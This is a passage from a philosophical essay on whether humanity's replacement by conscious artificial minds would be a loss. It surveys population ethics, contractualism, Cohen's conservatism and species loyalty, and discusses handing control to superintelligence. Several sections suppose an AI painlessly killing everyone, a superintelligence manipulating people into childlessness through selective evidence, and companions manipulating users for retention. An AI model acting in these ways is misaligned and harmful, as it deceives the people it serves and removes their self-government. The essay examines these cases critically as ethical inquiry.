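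The verdicts below assume that the artificial minds are conscious and blissful, and that the change harms nobody already alive. For the theories of what is good, the last column assumes that value simply adds up.

| Theory | Are humans replaceable without loss? | Best human share of the 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Yes, with a large gain | None |
| Desire satisfaction | Yes, if it is good to create desires and satisfy them | None, on the same condition |
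| Objective list | Yes, unless the list includes a good that only humans can have | None, with the same exception |
| Perfectionism | No, because human flourishing ends, though artificial flourishing may outweigh it | Probably none |
| Accelerationism | Yes, even by machines that feel nothing | None, unless humans add complexity more cheaply than machines do |
| Total view | Yes | None |
| Average view | Yes, if the minds are at least as well off as humans | None |
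| Critical-level view | Yes, if the minds are well above the critical level | None |
| Strict person-affecting view | The two worlds cannot be compared | No answer |
| Suffering-focused view | Yes, if the minds suffer less than humans do | None, and an empty world is at least as good as any |
| Benatar's asymmetry | Yes, even by nothing | None |
| Variable value, one population | Yes | None |
| Saturation view | Only if machines can have human kinds of experience | Small, or none if they can |
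| Separate goods, square-root returns | No, but the loss is tiny | About 0.1% with equal weights |
| Separate goods, logarithmic returns | No, and nothing can make up for the loss | w/(w + v): 1% with weights of 1 and 99 |

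## What is owed to people already alive

The theories in that table rank whole worlds, but people can have claims that do not depend on any ranking. Ana may refuse to sell her garden to a hotel chain even if the chain could make more people happy with it than she does, and she does not have to prove that the world is better if she keeps it. People alive when a superintelligence arrives would have such claims against anyone who wanted to kill them, stop them from having children or take over their government. These claims protect living people well but the species only indirectly.

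### Extinction as a great many deaths

Nearly everyone agrees that human extinction would be bad at least insofar as it caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will. Torres calls this the "consensus view" and notes that most people who would welcome humanity's end accept it too. An "equivalence view" holds that extinction would be bad only insofar as it did these things, so being extinct adds nothing to the badness of going extinct.

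Suppose a catastrophe kills 99 per cent of eight billion people and then kills the remaining 80 million. An equivalence theorist holds that the last 80 million deaths are as bad as any other 80 million. Parfit thought the last one per cent made a far bigger difference than the first 99, because their deaths would also prevent all future generations from existing.

Torres holds a qualified equivalence view but does not think it makes extinction a minor matter. Because nobody can feel the size of a very large number of deaths, Torres suggests breaking the number up, for example by writing a million deaths as 100,000 deaths ten times over. Eight billion deaths would need 80,000 such entries. Someone who accepts the equivalence view can work very hard to prevent a war with machines and still have no objection to the gentle fade-out.

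### Nobody to miss out

One argument for an equivalence view starts from utilitarianism. Critics had objected that utilitarians must accept a duty to have children whenever the children would be happy. Narveson (1967) replied in *Utilitarianism and New Generations* that this might follow if the aim were the greatest total happiness, but that Bentham and Mill wanted the greatest happiness of the greatest number, and it is much less clear that this aim gives people a reason to have children.

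Utilitarians judge an act by how it affects people's happiness, which presupposes that those people exist. *Utilitarianism and New Generations* derives from this an early form of the procreative asymmetry, the view that a child's own welfare can create a duty not to have the child, but not a duty to have it.

Broome (2005) calls Narveson's idea "the intuition of neutrality". He explains that we count a new person's effects on others, such as the joy she may bring her family or the resources she may use that others need, but not the goodness of her own life.

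Narveson (1983), in *On the survival of mankind*, applied similar reasoning to the species. People who do not exist cannot take part in a social contract or hold rights against us, so contractualists and libertarians have no basis for an obligation to keep humanity going. Utilitarians who count only people who will actually exist have no basis for one either. In *Population and Having Children Now*, Narveson says that people should have children if they want them, can afford them, expect them to have decent lives and do not injure others by having them.

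Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, sets out a more careful version, on which extinction by itself makes things neither better nor worse, and what matters is doing the best we can for each person who exists or ever will. Roberts thinks this neutrality is credible only with restrictions. Some restriction seems necessary, because treating any two worlds with different inhabitants as equally good leads to the contradiction described earlier.

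Narveson's utilitarianism still adds up gains and losses among existing beings, so if a billion blissful machines wanted some farmland, the happiness they gained from it might outweigh the early deaths of the farmers. A defender of the farmers needs a theory that does not add up gains and losses in this way.

### Objections that people could make

Contractualism is such a theory. In the version developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People have to object as individuals, on the basis of what a principle would mean for them, and many small complaints do not combine into a large one. Finneron-Burns applied this test in *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017). The argument runs roughly as follows:

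1. Causing or allowing extinction is wrong only if somebody could reasonably reject a principle that permits it.
2. That person's objection must concern how the principle would affect them.
3. People who never exist are not affected by anything, so the loss of their happy lives does not count as an objection.
4. The loss of science, art and intelligent life is not an objection in itself, although a living person may object that it makes her own life worse.
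5. Living people can object to pain, early death and psychological suffering.
6. So if extinction had no effect on living people's interests that they did not accept voluntarily, nobody could reject the principle, and extinction would not be wrong.

This protects the farmers much better. A machine that would be slightly happier with a field has a weaker complaint than the farmer who would die without it. Adding a billion other machines makes no difference, because each has only its own complaint. But if a single machine would lose a life far richer than the farmer's unless it got the field, its complaint might be stronger.

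Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) challenge the third step in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*. They argue that nothing in Finneron-Burns's theory, or in Frick's, rules out a claim to come into existence. Parfit thought that starting someone's life could benefit that person even though never existing would not have been worse for them. If he was right, possible people might have a complaint about missing that benefit.

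But humanity's defenders should be careful with this reply, because possible artificial minds would have such claims too, and the strongest claims would belong to those whose lives would go best.

### Killing everyone

All these views imply that it would be wrong, in almost any realistic case, for a superintelligence to kill everyone with drones or a synthetic pathogen. A harder case is Torres's example of a superintelligence that kills everyone instantly and without warning, so that nobody feels pain or fear. The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us because we no longer exist when it comes. An equivalence theorist who agreed with him might find nothing bad about this extinction.

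The same reasoning would excuse a nurse who painlessly killed a sleeping patient with no friends or family, which is a good reason to doubt it. The usual answer to Epicurus is that death harms people by depriving them of the life they would otherwise have had. Ana would lose her Sundays with her sister and any further progress on the cello. A contractualist can add that Ana has reason to reject any principle that lets somebody else decide when her life ends, however gently they end it.

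### Persuading everyone to have no children

Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone not to have children by convincing them that Benatar is right. Torres thinks equivalence theorists would presumably not object if the arguments were good and nobody was coerced.

Benatar's argument has weaknesses, so people might accept it by mistake. An honest mistake does not usually cancel consent. If a patient misjudges the odds and refuses an operation, the surgeon still must not operate. It is different if the surgeon misled him about the odds to make him refuse.

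A superintelligence could manipulate people without lying. To discourage them from having children, it might tell a lonely man how seldom grown-up children visit their parents and, after a bad night, show a mother of two research on sleep, while leaving out any evidence on the other side. One test is whether the persuasion would still work if people knew how the superintelligence had chosen what to tell them. A sound argument against having children would pass, because its premises would still be true if the listener knew why she was hearing them.

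Even if the superintelligence argues openly, it might be able to convince 99 listeners out of 100 of either conclusion. In that case, the fact that it has convinced someone is no evidence that the conclusion is true. People could protect themselves by having it argue both sides with equal effort, consulting one another, and waiting several years before acting. If they still did not want children after that, it would be hard to say that anyone had wronged them.

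### Drifting into childlessness

People might also stop having children without hearing any argument for it, because they find machines better company. An artificial companion would remember everything it was told and be easier to live with than a person. Fewer people would look for a human partner, the birth rate would stay too low to sustain the population, and humanity would eventually die out. Each person would have consented to spending evenings with a machine, and perhaps to a childless life, without consenting to the end of the species.

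If humanity ended because people chose not to have children, it would not follow that anyone had done wrong. People do not need their neighbours' permission to remain childless, so humanity could end without anyone agreeing to it, just as a village can empty without a vote to abandon it. But those choices have to be free. A company that trains its AI companions to act hurt whenever users go on a date is manipulating those users. A companion that keeps a 38-year-old woman as a customer by telling her there is no hurry to have children is also manipulating her.

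Even honest machines could leave people with a result none of them wanted. Suppose everyone in a town would rather go to the Saturday dance than stay in with a machine, but only if at least fifty others go. If attendance falls to forty, they will all stay at home, each choosing sensibly. A contractualist can count this as a loss to living people, and so can an equivalence theorist if it makes those people unhappy. The town could respond by advertising the dance or paying for a better band. If people knew all this and still preferred the machines, neither theory would give them a reason to change their minds.

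### The last generation

These views give strong reasons against killing, coercion and manipulation, but they do not treat the happiness of further generations as a reason to create them. Any reason to create them has to come from people already alive, who may well have one.

Torres suggests that going extinct could cause suffering that ordinary disasters do not, because people could no longer truthfully comfort one another by saying that it's not the end of the world. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that many people would lose heart if they knew humanity was about to end. Benatar suggests that the misery of a final generation might justify creating some new people after all, in what he calls a "phased extinction".

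For example, if each generation were a tenth the size of the one before, a population of eight billion would shrink to eight in nine generations, and very few people would have to face the end. But this would require about 890 million more people to be born, and Benatar believes coming into existence would seriously harm each of them.

Someone who thinks those lives would be good need not let the generations shrink. If people would be miserable without successors, they have a reason to have children, and their children may later have the same reason. This could keep humanity going indefinitely, even if the happiness a possible person would have is never a reason to create them. But people have this reason only while the lack of successors would distress them. People in the gentle fade-out are content, and a superintelligence might learn to relieve the distress of those who are not.

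The wish to have children is a firmer basis for continuing the species. Most would-be parents want a child for its own sake, not to relieve despair about humanity's future, and other people need a very strong reason to stop them. Secretly putting a contraceptive in the water supply would violate their freedom even if nobody ever found out. So if enough people want children, and nobody may prevent them, humanity can continue even if an impartial judge would prefer otherwise. In practice, reproductive freedom may protect the species better than any argument about the value of the future.

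But the freedom to have children is not a reason to have them, and it gives would-be parents no claim on anyone else's body. If Ana's niece has the only baby in the district, she cannot demand that her neighbours have children so that hers has playmates. She might reasonably ask for a midwife and a school, as families in a shrinking village ask the council to keep the bus running. If the superintelligence closed every maternity ward because so few people used them, people would still be allowed to have babies, but doing so would be much more dangerous.

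### Handing over control

People may also have a claim to collective self-government, which they could lose without dying out. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a vision called "handover", in which humanity gives a godlike AI control of its future and lives on in comfort. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that handover was not his preferred outcome but was much better than everyone dying. Teslo objects that it is hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would consent to handover.

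The dispute became public on 25 November 2026, when *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic thought humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems. According to Mills, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others hold that refusing to give AI control becomes irrational or even unethical once it is demonstrably better at curing diseases and preventing disasters. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should use if the cars are safer than human drivers.

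Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he compared the question to the old argument about autocracy, that greater efficiency does not justify giving up self-determination. He also distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a particular task, such as designing a cancer drug.

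Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds this matches what Amodei has consistently said in public, but thinks no AI company has a better plan than handover, other than not building superintelligence. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Amodei's remarks give both sides some support. Mills reports that he has said people will want to turn safety-critical decisions over to AI, but also that they will often want to keep control themselves, even where AI would decide better.

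The car example does not justify handover, whatever Amodei believes. A passenger who lets a machine drive still chooses the destination. Governments also set goals, such as how much to spend on the old and how much on the young, and people may have a right to make such choices even if they make them badly. Bentham's Bulldog proposes leaving most high-stakes decisions to AIs. This proposal is most persuasive for decisions about animals or artificial minds, because a right to govern ourselves does not include a right to govern them, and less persuasive for decisions that mainly affect the people making them.

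In a democracy, a parliament can let a central bank set interest rates and later take the power back. Taking power back from a superintelligence could be much harder, even if it did not resist. A comment on *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* warns that keeping human institutions in place may not be enough, because they could atrophy. After fifty years without making a difficult decision, a parliament might still have the legal power to take control back from the AI but not know how to run the country without it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits might prevent that loss of ability, but possibly by ruling out a superintelligence that could do everything humans do.

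### Losing control and ceasing to exist

Humans could survive for a million years with no say in anything important, like the "pet Labradors" Musk has compared future humans to. They could also freely decide not to have children and keep full control of their affairs until the last few people died. Someone who cares most about the survival of the species would prefer the first future, though someone who cares most about self-rule might prefer the second.

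Contractualists have a particular reason to distinguish human extinction from survival under an AI that humanity cannot dismiss. If humanity dies out, no later people will exist to object, but people born under such an AI can object that an earlier generation gave away their right to govern themselves. Unlike people who decide to have no children, people who permanently hand over power are choosing for their grandchildren as well as themselves, so even a unanimous vote for handover would not include everyone who had to live with the result.

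Losing control would also make people's other rights less secure, because people could no longer enforce them. If the superintelligence later decided to limit human births, people could only hope to persuade it not to.

But keeping control would not commit people to continuing the species. A parliament could decide that humanity should go on, and pay for nurseries and long parental leave. It could not order anyone to have a baby without violating people's freedom to decide for themselves whether to have children. For the same reason, if it decided that humanity should end, it would have no right to stop the last couple who wanted a child.

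## Whether humanity has a value that nothing better could replace

A language can die out without anyone being silenced, because parents choose to raise their children in a more useful one, and the children may do better in life as a result. Many people still think something valuable is lost, and would think so even if the new language had better poetry. They might say the same if humanity gently faded out. If they are right, humanity has a claim to continue that does not depend on how useful or happy humans are, or on anyone's rights.

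### Swapping a good thing for a better one

The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defended "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something of greater value could take its place. Suppose the Louvre could scrape the paint off the *Mona Lisa* and have an artist paint a picture on the panel that was certain to be slightly better. On Cohen's view, the Louvre has a reason not to do this, because the *Mona Lisa* already exists and is valuable. If all that mattered was how much beauty the world contained, the Louvre should make the swap. But a director who did so would be treating the painting like a banknote, which nobody minds exchanging for another of the same value.

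Cohen distinguished two ways of valuing something beyond counting the value in it. People can value it as the particular valuable thing it is, as they do the *Mona Lisa*, or because of its special relation to them. Cohen would not have traded his old, misshapen pencil eraser for a new one, though he did not expect anybody else to care about it. Such attachments give partial reasons, which depend on a person's own relation to the thing. An impartial claim for humanity has to rest on the kind of value the painting has, which would give even a visitor from another galaxy a reason to leave humanity alone.

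In a 2007 essay on immigration and culture, Samuel Scheffler connected valuing a thing with wanting it to last. If a woman says she values the town's brass band but sees no reason to keep it going, it is hard to believe her. There are exceptions, such as fireworks, which people can love without wanting them to last. Scheffler's point is about what valuing involves, not what deserves to be valued, so it cannot show that humanity should last. But many people do seem to value humanity in a way that involves wanting it to last. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* presents Scheffler's argument that, in one specific sense, our own survival matters less to us than the survival of the species.

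In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) turns these ideas into a reason for having further generations. He holds that humanity has final value because of its capacities for complex language, rational thought, art and science, its sensitivity to moral reasons and its sense of history. He compares it to natural wonders and great works of art, and thinks the right response to them includes wanting them to survive. Humans die, so humanity can survive only if new ones are born. He concludes that we have reason to ensure that there are future people, even if the happiness a possible person would have gives us no reason to create that person.

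Frick's argument has an advantage over those that count happy lives. If only the number of happy lives mattered, trillions of people living at once and then vanishing would be as good as the same number spread over a million years. Frick can prefer the longer history without thinking that the world should hold as many people as possible, because one can cherish a thing without wanting more of it. According to Queen's University, Clifton raises the judgement that losing a utopian future seems terrible but losing a dystopian one does not, even though a crowded enough dystopia could contain more happiness in total. Frick's view fits this judgement because he thinks we have reason to keep humanity flourishing, not to see that it "grimly soldiers on".

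### People, cultures or the species

Finneron-Burns identifies a problem with the claim that one can cherish a thing without wanting more of it. Egypt can preserve the Great Sphinx without carving another, but if we cherish every living human and create no more, humanity will be gone in about a century. Finneron-Burns suggests that humanity is more like a forest, which we can preserve without planting a second one but not without replacing the trees that die. The comparison helps Frick only if humanity is something more than the people alive at any moment, as a forest is more than its present trees.

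If the value belonged to individuals, the fade-out would not violate it. Ana would have good doctors until she died, and having a baby would not preserve her.

Cultures are a better candidate for this kind of value. Frick imagines humans who exist as separate generations, each starting from nothing and unaware of the one before. The species survives, but Frick thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost. But cultures can pass beyond the descendants of the people who began them. A fiddler from Osaka can keep an Irish tune alive, and an artificial mind that grew up with the tune could presumably do so too.

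That leaves the species, perhaps together with its cultures. The qualities that make a thing valuable need not be unique to it. The *Mona Lisa* is valuable because it is beautiful, and the Louvre still has reason to keep it when more beautiful paintings exist. In the same way, humanity could be valuable for its rationality and art, and we could have reason to preserve humanity itself, even though the artificial minds in the fade-out share everything Frick admires about humans, from language to moral sensitivity. This step depends entirely on Cohen's principle. Without it, a defender of the species would have to find some good quality that humans have and machines cannot.

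It also has to be true that replacing humans would end the valuable thing rather than continue it with new members. Finneron-Burns notes that Ord describes humanity as something that lasts while individuals come and go. A football club lasts in this way, and it can sign players from anywhere. If humanity resembles a club, artificial minds brought up among humans could join it and carry it on after the last human had died. If it is more like an oak wood, they could not, because replacing each dead oak with a spruce would eventually leave a spruce wood.

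Finneron-Burns's definition of humanity includes human bodies, and she concludes that it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct. This follows from her definition if the question is only whether humanity survives. It is much harder to accept as a judgment of the whole outcome, because it gives no weight to a planet full of contented artificial minds. A person can think that losing humans is a real loss and still prefer such a planet to an empty one.

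### Handing the value on

Lavazza and Vilaça hold that humans collectively have "absolute intrinsic value" as sentient, conscious and rational beings. Intrinsic value depends only on a thing's own nature, so artificial heirs with the same nature would have it too. The claim therefore gives less reason not to replace humans than Cohen's view does, even though it sounds stronger.

The idea of these heirs comes partly from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother wants a robot to learn to imitate her sick daughter so that it can replace her if she dies. The robot might comfort the mother, and might even be a person who mattered as much as the girl, but the mother would still have lost her daughter. Someone who values humanity as Cohen valued existing things would likewise see its replacement by these heirs as a loss, even if the heirs mattered as much as humans.

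In a commentary on the proposal, the philosopher Walter Glannon questioned whether creating such successors would produce any value. Lavazza and Vilaça replied that even if the successors felt nothing, they could be useful to beings that did. They could act as "active witnesses" to what humans had done, try to develop conscious machines, or restart processes like those that first led to conscious life on Earth. But unless something conscious eventually came of the successors' work, their witnessing would have no more value than a plaque on an empty planet, and anything conscious that did come of it would be a new valuable thing rather than the survival of the old one.

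Glannon also asked whether machines would be categorically different from us. In response, Lavazza and Vilaça cite an experiment in which ChatGPT-4 took a personality questionnaire and played games that test trust, fairness and cooperation. Its behaviour closely resembled that of people sampled from many countries. But chatbots learn from human writing, so the resemblance does not show that they share whatever gives humans their value. For Cohen, even a perfect likeness would not be enough, just as a perfect copy of the *Mona Lisa* would not replace the original.

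Glannon doubted that machines selected for good behaviour would be superior to people, who have the "freedom to fall", and Lavazza and Vilaça agree that nothing guarantees better successors than us, because any standard for choosing them would be a human one. In their reply to Erler, another critic, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) add that the successors would be worth creating, but not as a way to hasten our extinction because we are imperfect. Most people would agree, just as they would object to hastening a grandfather's death because his heirs were nicer. But if the successors have the same intrinsic value as we do, it is not clear why humans should be kept once the successors exist, though Cohen's principle would provide a reason.

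### How many humans, and at what cost?

Even by the most cautious estimate, 40,000 people would be enough to preserve the species. The first few thousand would matter most, as Hurka's idea about small populations also implies.

Preserving human cultures would take more people. If each of the about 7,000 living languages needed 5,000 speakers to stay in everyday use, that would require 35 million people, less than half of one per cent of the present population. A conservative might object that humanity as it exists now includes Lagos and São Paulo, and that a few island communities would preserve only a small part of it. This objection supports keeping a larger reserve, but it doesn't support a world without machines.

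The next difficulty is how much well-being we might give up by honouring Cohen's bias. The bias is not absolute, and Harry (2007) reports in *The Truth in Conservatism* that Cohen, in an earlier version of the paper, declined to say how far we should honour it when it conflicts with other truths. Refusing a slightly better painting gives up little, but in the earlier example, 100 units of resources produce 100 units of well-being if they go to humans and 100,000 if they go to blissful artificial minds.

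Let F be the final value of humanity's survival, measured in the same units as well-being, and suppose a reserve secures all of it. A reserve with 0.01 units of resources reduces total well-being by 9.99 units, so it is worth having if F is greater than 9.99. That is roughly the well-being in ten million ordinary human lives, and many people would say the survival of the species matters at least that much. Keeping all 100 units of resources for humans would be better than full replacement only if F were above 99,900. Even then, the reserve would be better still, because it secures the same F with a ten-thousandth of the resources.

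F would have to be much larger if keeping humanity safe required a real sacrifice. Suppose again that limits on AI would halve the total to 50,000, and that without them there is a 30 per cent chance of human extinction. The limits are worth having only if 0.3 × F is more than 50,000, so F must be above about 167,000, and humanity's survival would have to matter more than all the happiness in the machine civilisation.

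Fanciullo (2024) argues in *Why prevent human extinction?* that views like Frick's cannot plausibly resolve conflicts of this kind. If F is finite, a big enough gain in welfare will outweigh it, and the gains available to a civilisation spread across galaxies are very big. If no gain could outweigh F, we would have to accept any amount of misery for the slightest increase in humanity's chance of survival. Finneron-Burns raises a similar worry about cutting carbon emissions so deeply that people suffered for the sake of the species. Fanciullo concludes that our reasons to prevent extinction come only from the welfare of future lives, although he grants that views like Frick's seem more plausible at first.

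That conclusion seems too quick. People often weigh different kinds of value without an exchange rate. In a fire, a museum guard should rescue a child before the *Mona Lisa*, but should not let the painting burn to save a visitor from a headache. The lack of a precise figure for F does not show that it is zero. But the example also suggests that saving someone's life usually matters more than preserving things, which is less encouraging for humanity because the artificial minds would also be individuals whose lives matter.

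A defender of Frick can answer that the artificial minds, unlike the child in the museum, do not exist. If their happiness is no reason to create them, nothing offsets the loss of humanity. Frick discusses an objection from Broome that challenges this answer. If neutrality about adding happy people means that worlds with different populations are only roughly comparable, the extra people can cancel out a harm. A road that ruins a village is bad, but if it also leads to a thousand extra births, the world with the road may be only roughly comparable to the world without it, and so no longer worse. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy. By the same reasoning, losing humanity would be bad, but losing humanity and gaining a billion blissful minds might not be. Frick's defender could avoid this by claiming only that we have reason to preserve humanity, not that the world without it would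 be worse.

### Attachment to whatever already exists

People tend to favour what they already have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Of those with reliable service, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it, and only 5.7 per cent preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3 per cent chose to keep their unreliable service, and only 5.8 per cent wanted the better one. It is unlikely that so many customers in both groups happened to start with what suited them best.

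Bostrom and Ord propose detecting this bias by asking anyone who opposes a change to consider the opposite change. If both seem bad, the person needs to explain why the present situation is better than either. For example, people who object to raising human intelligence would usually object to lowering it too, so they should explain why the current level is just right. Good explanations can include the burden of switching or the risk of something going wrong.

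We can apply the same test to replacement. If artificial minds had lived on Earth for 300,000 years, hardly anyone would agree to let them fade out and give their resources to humans, whose lives would be worse than theirs. If we also refuse to let humans fade out in favour of artificial minds, we seem to be siding with whoever got here first. Bostrom and Ord note that the test is less decisive when the change is very large, and few changes are larger than this one. But the test still suggests that we need a reason for preferring the present arrangement.

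Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that Cohen's principle can be that reason. The principle is supposed to favour existing things, so a conservative would expect to reject the swap in both directions. But it does not favour everything familiar. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road, without accidents or cost. Parliament would have no reason to refuse for the sake of driving on the left, because that is not valuable for its own sake. Nebel calls the defence "partial" because a reason to keep something valuable can still be outweighed.

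Nebel shows that a preference for what exists can be rational if Cohen's principle is true. The cases meant to support the principle are less convincing when applied to the fade-out. Nebel uses the biblical story of Job, whose children die and who later has ten more. Job should obviously not regard this as an even exchange, but the first children lost their lives and he lost people he loved, which is enough to explain why. In the fade-out nobody loses a child. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) makes the broader criticism that ordinary theories of value can account for our judgements about Cohen's own cases, although it describes a different case that would support him.

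There are at least two rival explanations of why we want to keep things. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that historical significance could itself be a source of final value, as it seems to be for the grandmother's ring. A better painting would lack the *Mona Lisa*'s history, so scraping the panel to make room for it might lower the total value. This explanation is fairly favorable to humanity, whose history includes inventing writing and building the first thinking machines. But that history only adds to humanity's value, which a large enough gain could still outweigh.

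Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, traces the reason to preserve things to the attachments people form and the pain of breaking them. If that is the whole explanation, there is no reason to preserve humanity when the last humans are content for the species to end, because no human will be left to miss it after they die. There would be a reason only if the artificial minds had grown attached to us.

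The dying language is a closer match than Job, because a language can disappear without anyone suffering. Some people think its loss is bad even if nobody ever misses it, while others think a language matters only to those who speak it or would like to. Because people disagree even about this simple case, Cohen's principle is a respectable but unproven reason to keep humanity.

### An earlier or a later end

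Humanity will inevitably end. In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) argues that it does not matter when, from an impersonal point of view. Suppose that humanity lasts until the year 3000 in one history and until the year 300,000 in another, with equally good lives in both. A supporter of the total view would call the longer history better because it contains more happiness. Someone who rejects the total view needs another reason to want a longer history, and length alone does not seem to be one, just as a film is not better merely because it is longer.

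Cohen's principle can survive this challenge, because it applies to people who live while the valuable thing exists. A curator has reason to protect a fresco from damp this winter, even though it will crumble eventually. A historian considering all of time might not care whether it lasted six hundred years or seven hundred. The curator's reason is impartial, since anyone in the job would have it, but it depends on living while the fresco exists. Lenman could answer that if the fresco's lasting longer makes nothing better, it is odd for every curator in turn to have a reason to make it last.

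Lenman does not think people are foolish to care about the species, but he sees their concern as local and personal. They want successors who will think about them and their work. This desire can be an admirable part of a life, but not if it leads them to have children they expect to suffer terribly. Handfield likewise thinks the main reasons for prolonging the species will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects impartial reasons to eventually favour hastening extinction, which could leave those generations with a tragic conflict of duties.

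Artificial minds could meet much of the need that Lenman describes. One of them might, for example, become a devoted reader of a minor novelist whose books no human has opened in fifty years. But they couldn't satisfy a man who wants to be remembered by his own great-grandchildren.

### A complete archive

Suppose that the artificial civilisation keeps every written record, down to the shopping lists, and a recording of every memory that the last humans agreed to share. Its curators are conscious, and some of them weep when they read the letters. This civilisation would have both knowledge of humanity and affection for it.

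A world of artificial minds without humans might even have living human cultures. When Ned Maddrell, the last native speaker of Manx from the time before its revival, died in 1974, the language survived in recordings and in the speech of people who had learned it as adults. Children on the Isle of Man now attend a school that teaches in Manx. Artificial minds could keep any human language alive in the same way and write new songs in it.

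But no human baby would ever fall asleep to a lullaby again. The archive might perfectly record how it felt for Ana to learn the cello at seventy, but no other human would ever have that experience. If artificial minds could have such experiences too, the world would still contain them. The only loss left would be humanity itself, an unbroken line of parents and children going back to the first humans.

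If the archive included frozen embryos, the curators could raise children from them, and the human line would resume after a gap. Anyone who accepts Cohen's principle has a reason to want the curators to keep the embryos, and a stronger reason to want humans not to die out, because the principle is about keeping valuable things, not bringing them back. Someone who rejects the principle can ask what the line of descent is worth apart from the lives in it, and may see no reason to thaw the embryos if the same resources could support happier minds.

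## Whether loyalty to one's own species is a moral reason

A mother at a school sports day can cheer for her son without thinking that he is the best runner or that the other parents should cheer for him too. Someone might similarly want humanity to continue because humans are her own kind. She would not have to show that humans are happier than machines, or that humanity is irreplaceable in the way Cohen thought the *Mona Lisa* was.

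Loyalty to one's own species resembles both self-interest and morality. It favours some beings because of who the agent is, as self-interest does, but it can also lead people to make sacrifices, as morality can. Ana will live out her life in comfort whether or not anyone is born after her, but she might still vote for higher taxes to keep a maternity ward open out of loyalty to humanity. People also blame one another for disloyalty. They may call someone a traitor for betraying his country, but not for neglecting his own health.

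### Wise aliens

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended loyalty to the species in *The Human Prejudice*. He thought that nothing matters to the universe, but that humans can still matter more to us than other beings do. For example, when we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send help without first asking how clever or self-aware they are.

Critics call loyalty to one's own species speciesism. The philosopher Peter Singer, who popularized the word, defined it as a bias towards the interests of one's own species and against those of others, according to *Science and Speciesism*. The critics hold that comparable interests deserve equal consideration regardless of species, and that "she's one of us" is no better a reason to favor someone when "us" means humans than when it means white people.

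Williams saw a difference between racism and favouring humans. When racists had to justify themselves, they seldom cited race alone. They added false claims about intelligence or character. People who say "it's a human being" don't usually add anything, and it is hard to see what they could add that would help. They could point to human languages and libraries, but the diversity of insects is also impressive, and preferring libraries is itself a human preference. Williams admitted that, despite this difference, favouring humans could still be a prejudice.

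Williams imagined aliens who, unlike other animals, could ask us to justify ourselves. They are benevolent, reasonable and better than we are at running peaceful societies, and they propose to painlessly remove our prejudices and any troublesome parts of our culture. He then supposed that they study our history and conclude that our prejudices are incurable, and that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. Some humans might side with the aliens on principle, while others would resist under the banner "Defend humanity". Williams compared the resisters to Basques defending their identity against assimilation. He thought that loyalty to one's species is an ethical idea we already have, and that we rarely spell it out only because no other creature on Earth could appeal to loyalty to its own species.

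He argued that people who had given up all special concern for humans could not be sure that their reluctance to go was more than another prejudice, and that the only question left would be "Which side are you on?" He did not say that the aliens would be right.

Grau (2016) reports in *A Sensible Speciesism?* that Singer replied that he is on the side that does what is right. Singer finds it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could ever see no alternative to removing us, but he thinks that if it really happened, we should overrule our tribal instincts. His answer is brave and consistent, but it does not show that loyalty is irrelevant to what is right, which is the point in dispute.

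Williams's argument has a similar gap. The university lecture notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* point out that critics of speciesism don't need a cosmic point of view either. Someone who thinks that humans matter no more than other conscious beings is also making a human judgement. So the absence of a cosmic point of view allows loyalty to humans but gives us no reason to adopt it.

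### As arbitrary as race?

Savulescu argues that belonging to a species is only a matter of chromosomes or of who can interbreed with whom, and is as morally irrelevant as skin colour. He thinks we really value traits such as consciousness and rationality. If we discovered that half the people on Earth were made of silicon, we probably wouldn't think any less of them, and Savulescu concludes that we never cared about species itself.

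Grau replies that we would still regard our silicon neighbours as human. In everyday life "human" means the kind of being that we are, not a genetic code, and people had this idea long before anyone knew about genes.

This rescues loyalty to humanity, but if a silicon neighbour can be one of us, perhaps an artificial mind that grew up next door can be too. The last humans in the fade-out have lived among such minds for decades and might reasonably think of them as their own kind. Loyalty would then give no reason to prefer human successors. Loyalty to *Homo sapiens* in particular has to rely on the biology that Savulescu dismisses.

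Loyalty based on an arbitrary tie is not always prejudice. Few people would call a father a bigot for favoring his daughter, though she is no better than the girl next door and he would have loved a different child just as much. Critics of species loyalty who accept family loyalty but reject racial loyalty need to explain the difference. Perhaps a father and daughter share a life, while strangers of the same race only resemble each other. That would also count against loyalty to the species, since nearly all humans are strangers to one another. Or perhaps racial loyalty is objectionable because people have used it to justify mistreating outsiders. In that case, loyalty to humanity could be acceptable within limits. A father may pay for his daughter's piano lessons even if the money would do more for another child, but he may not steal the other child's dinner. Similarly, loyal humans could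 keep their homes and go on having children, but loyalty would not excuse enslaving conscious machines.

### An argument at a birthday party

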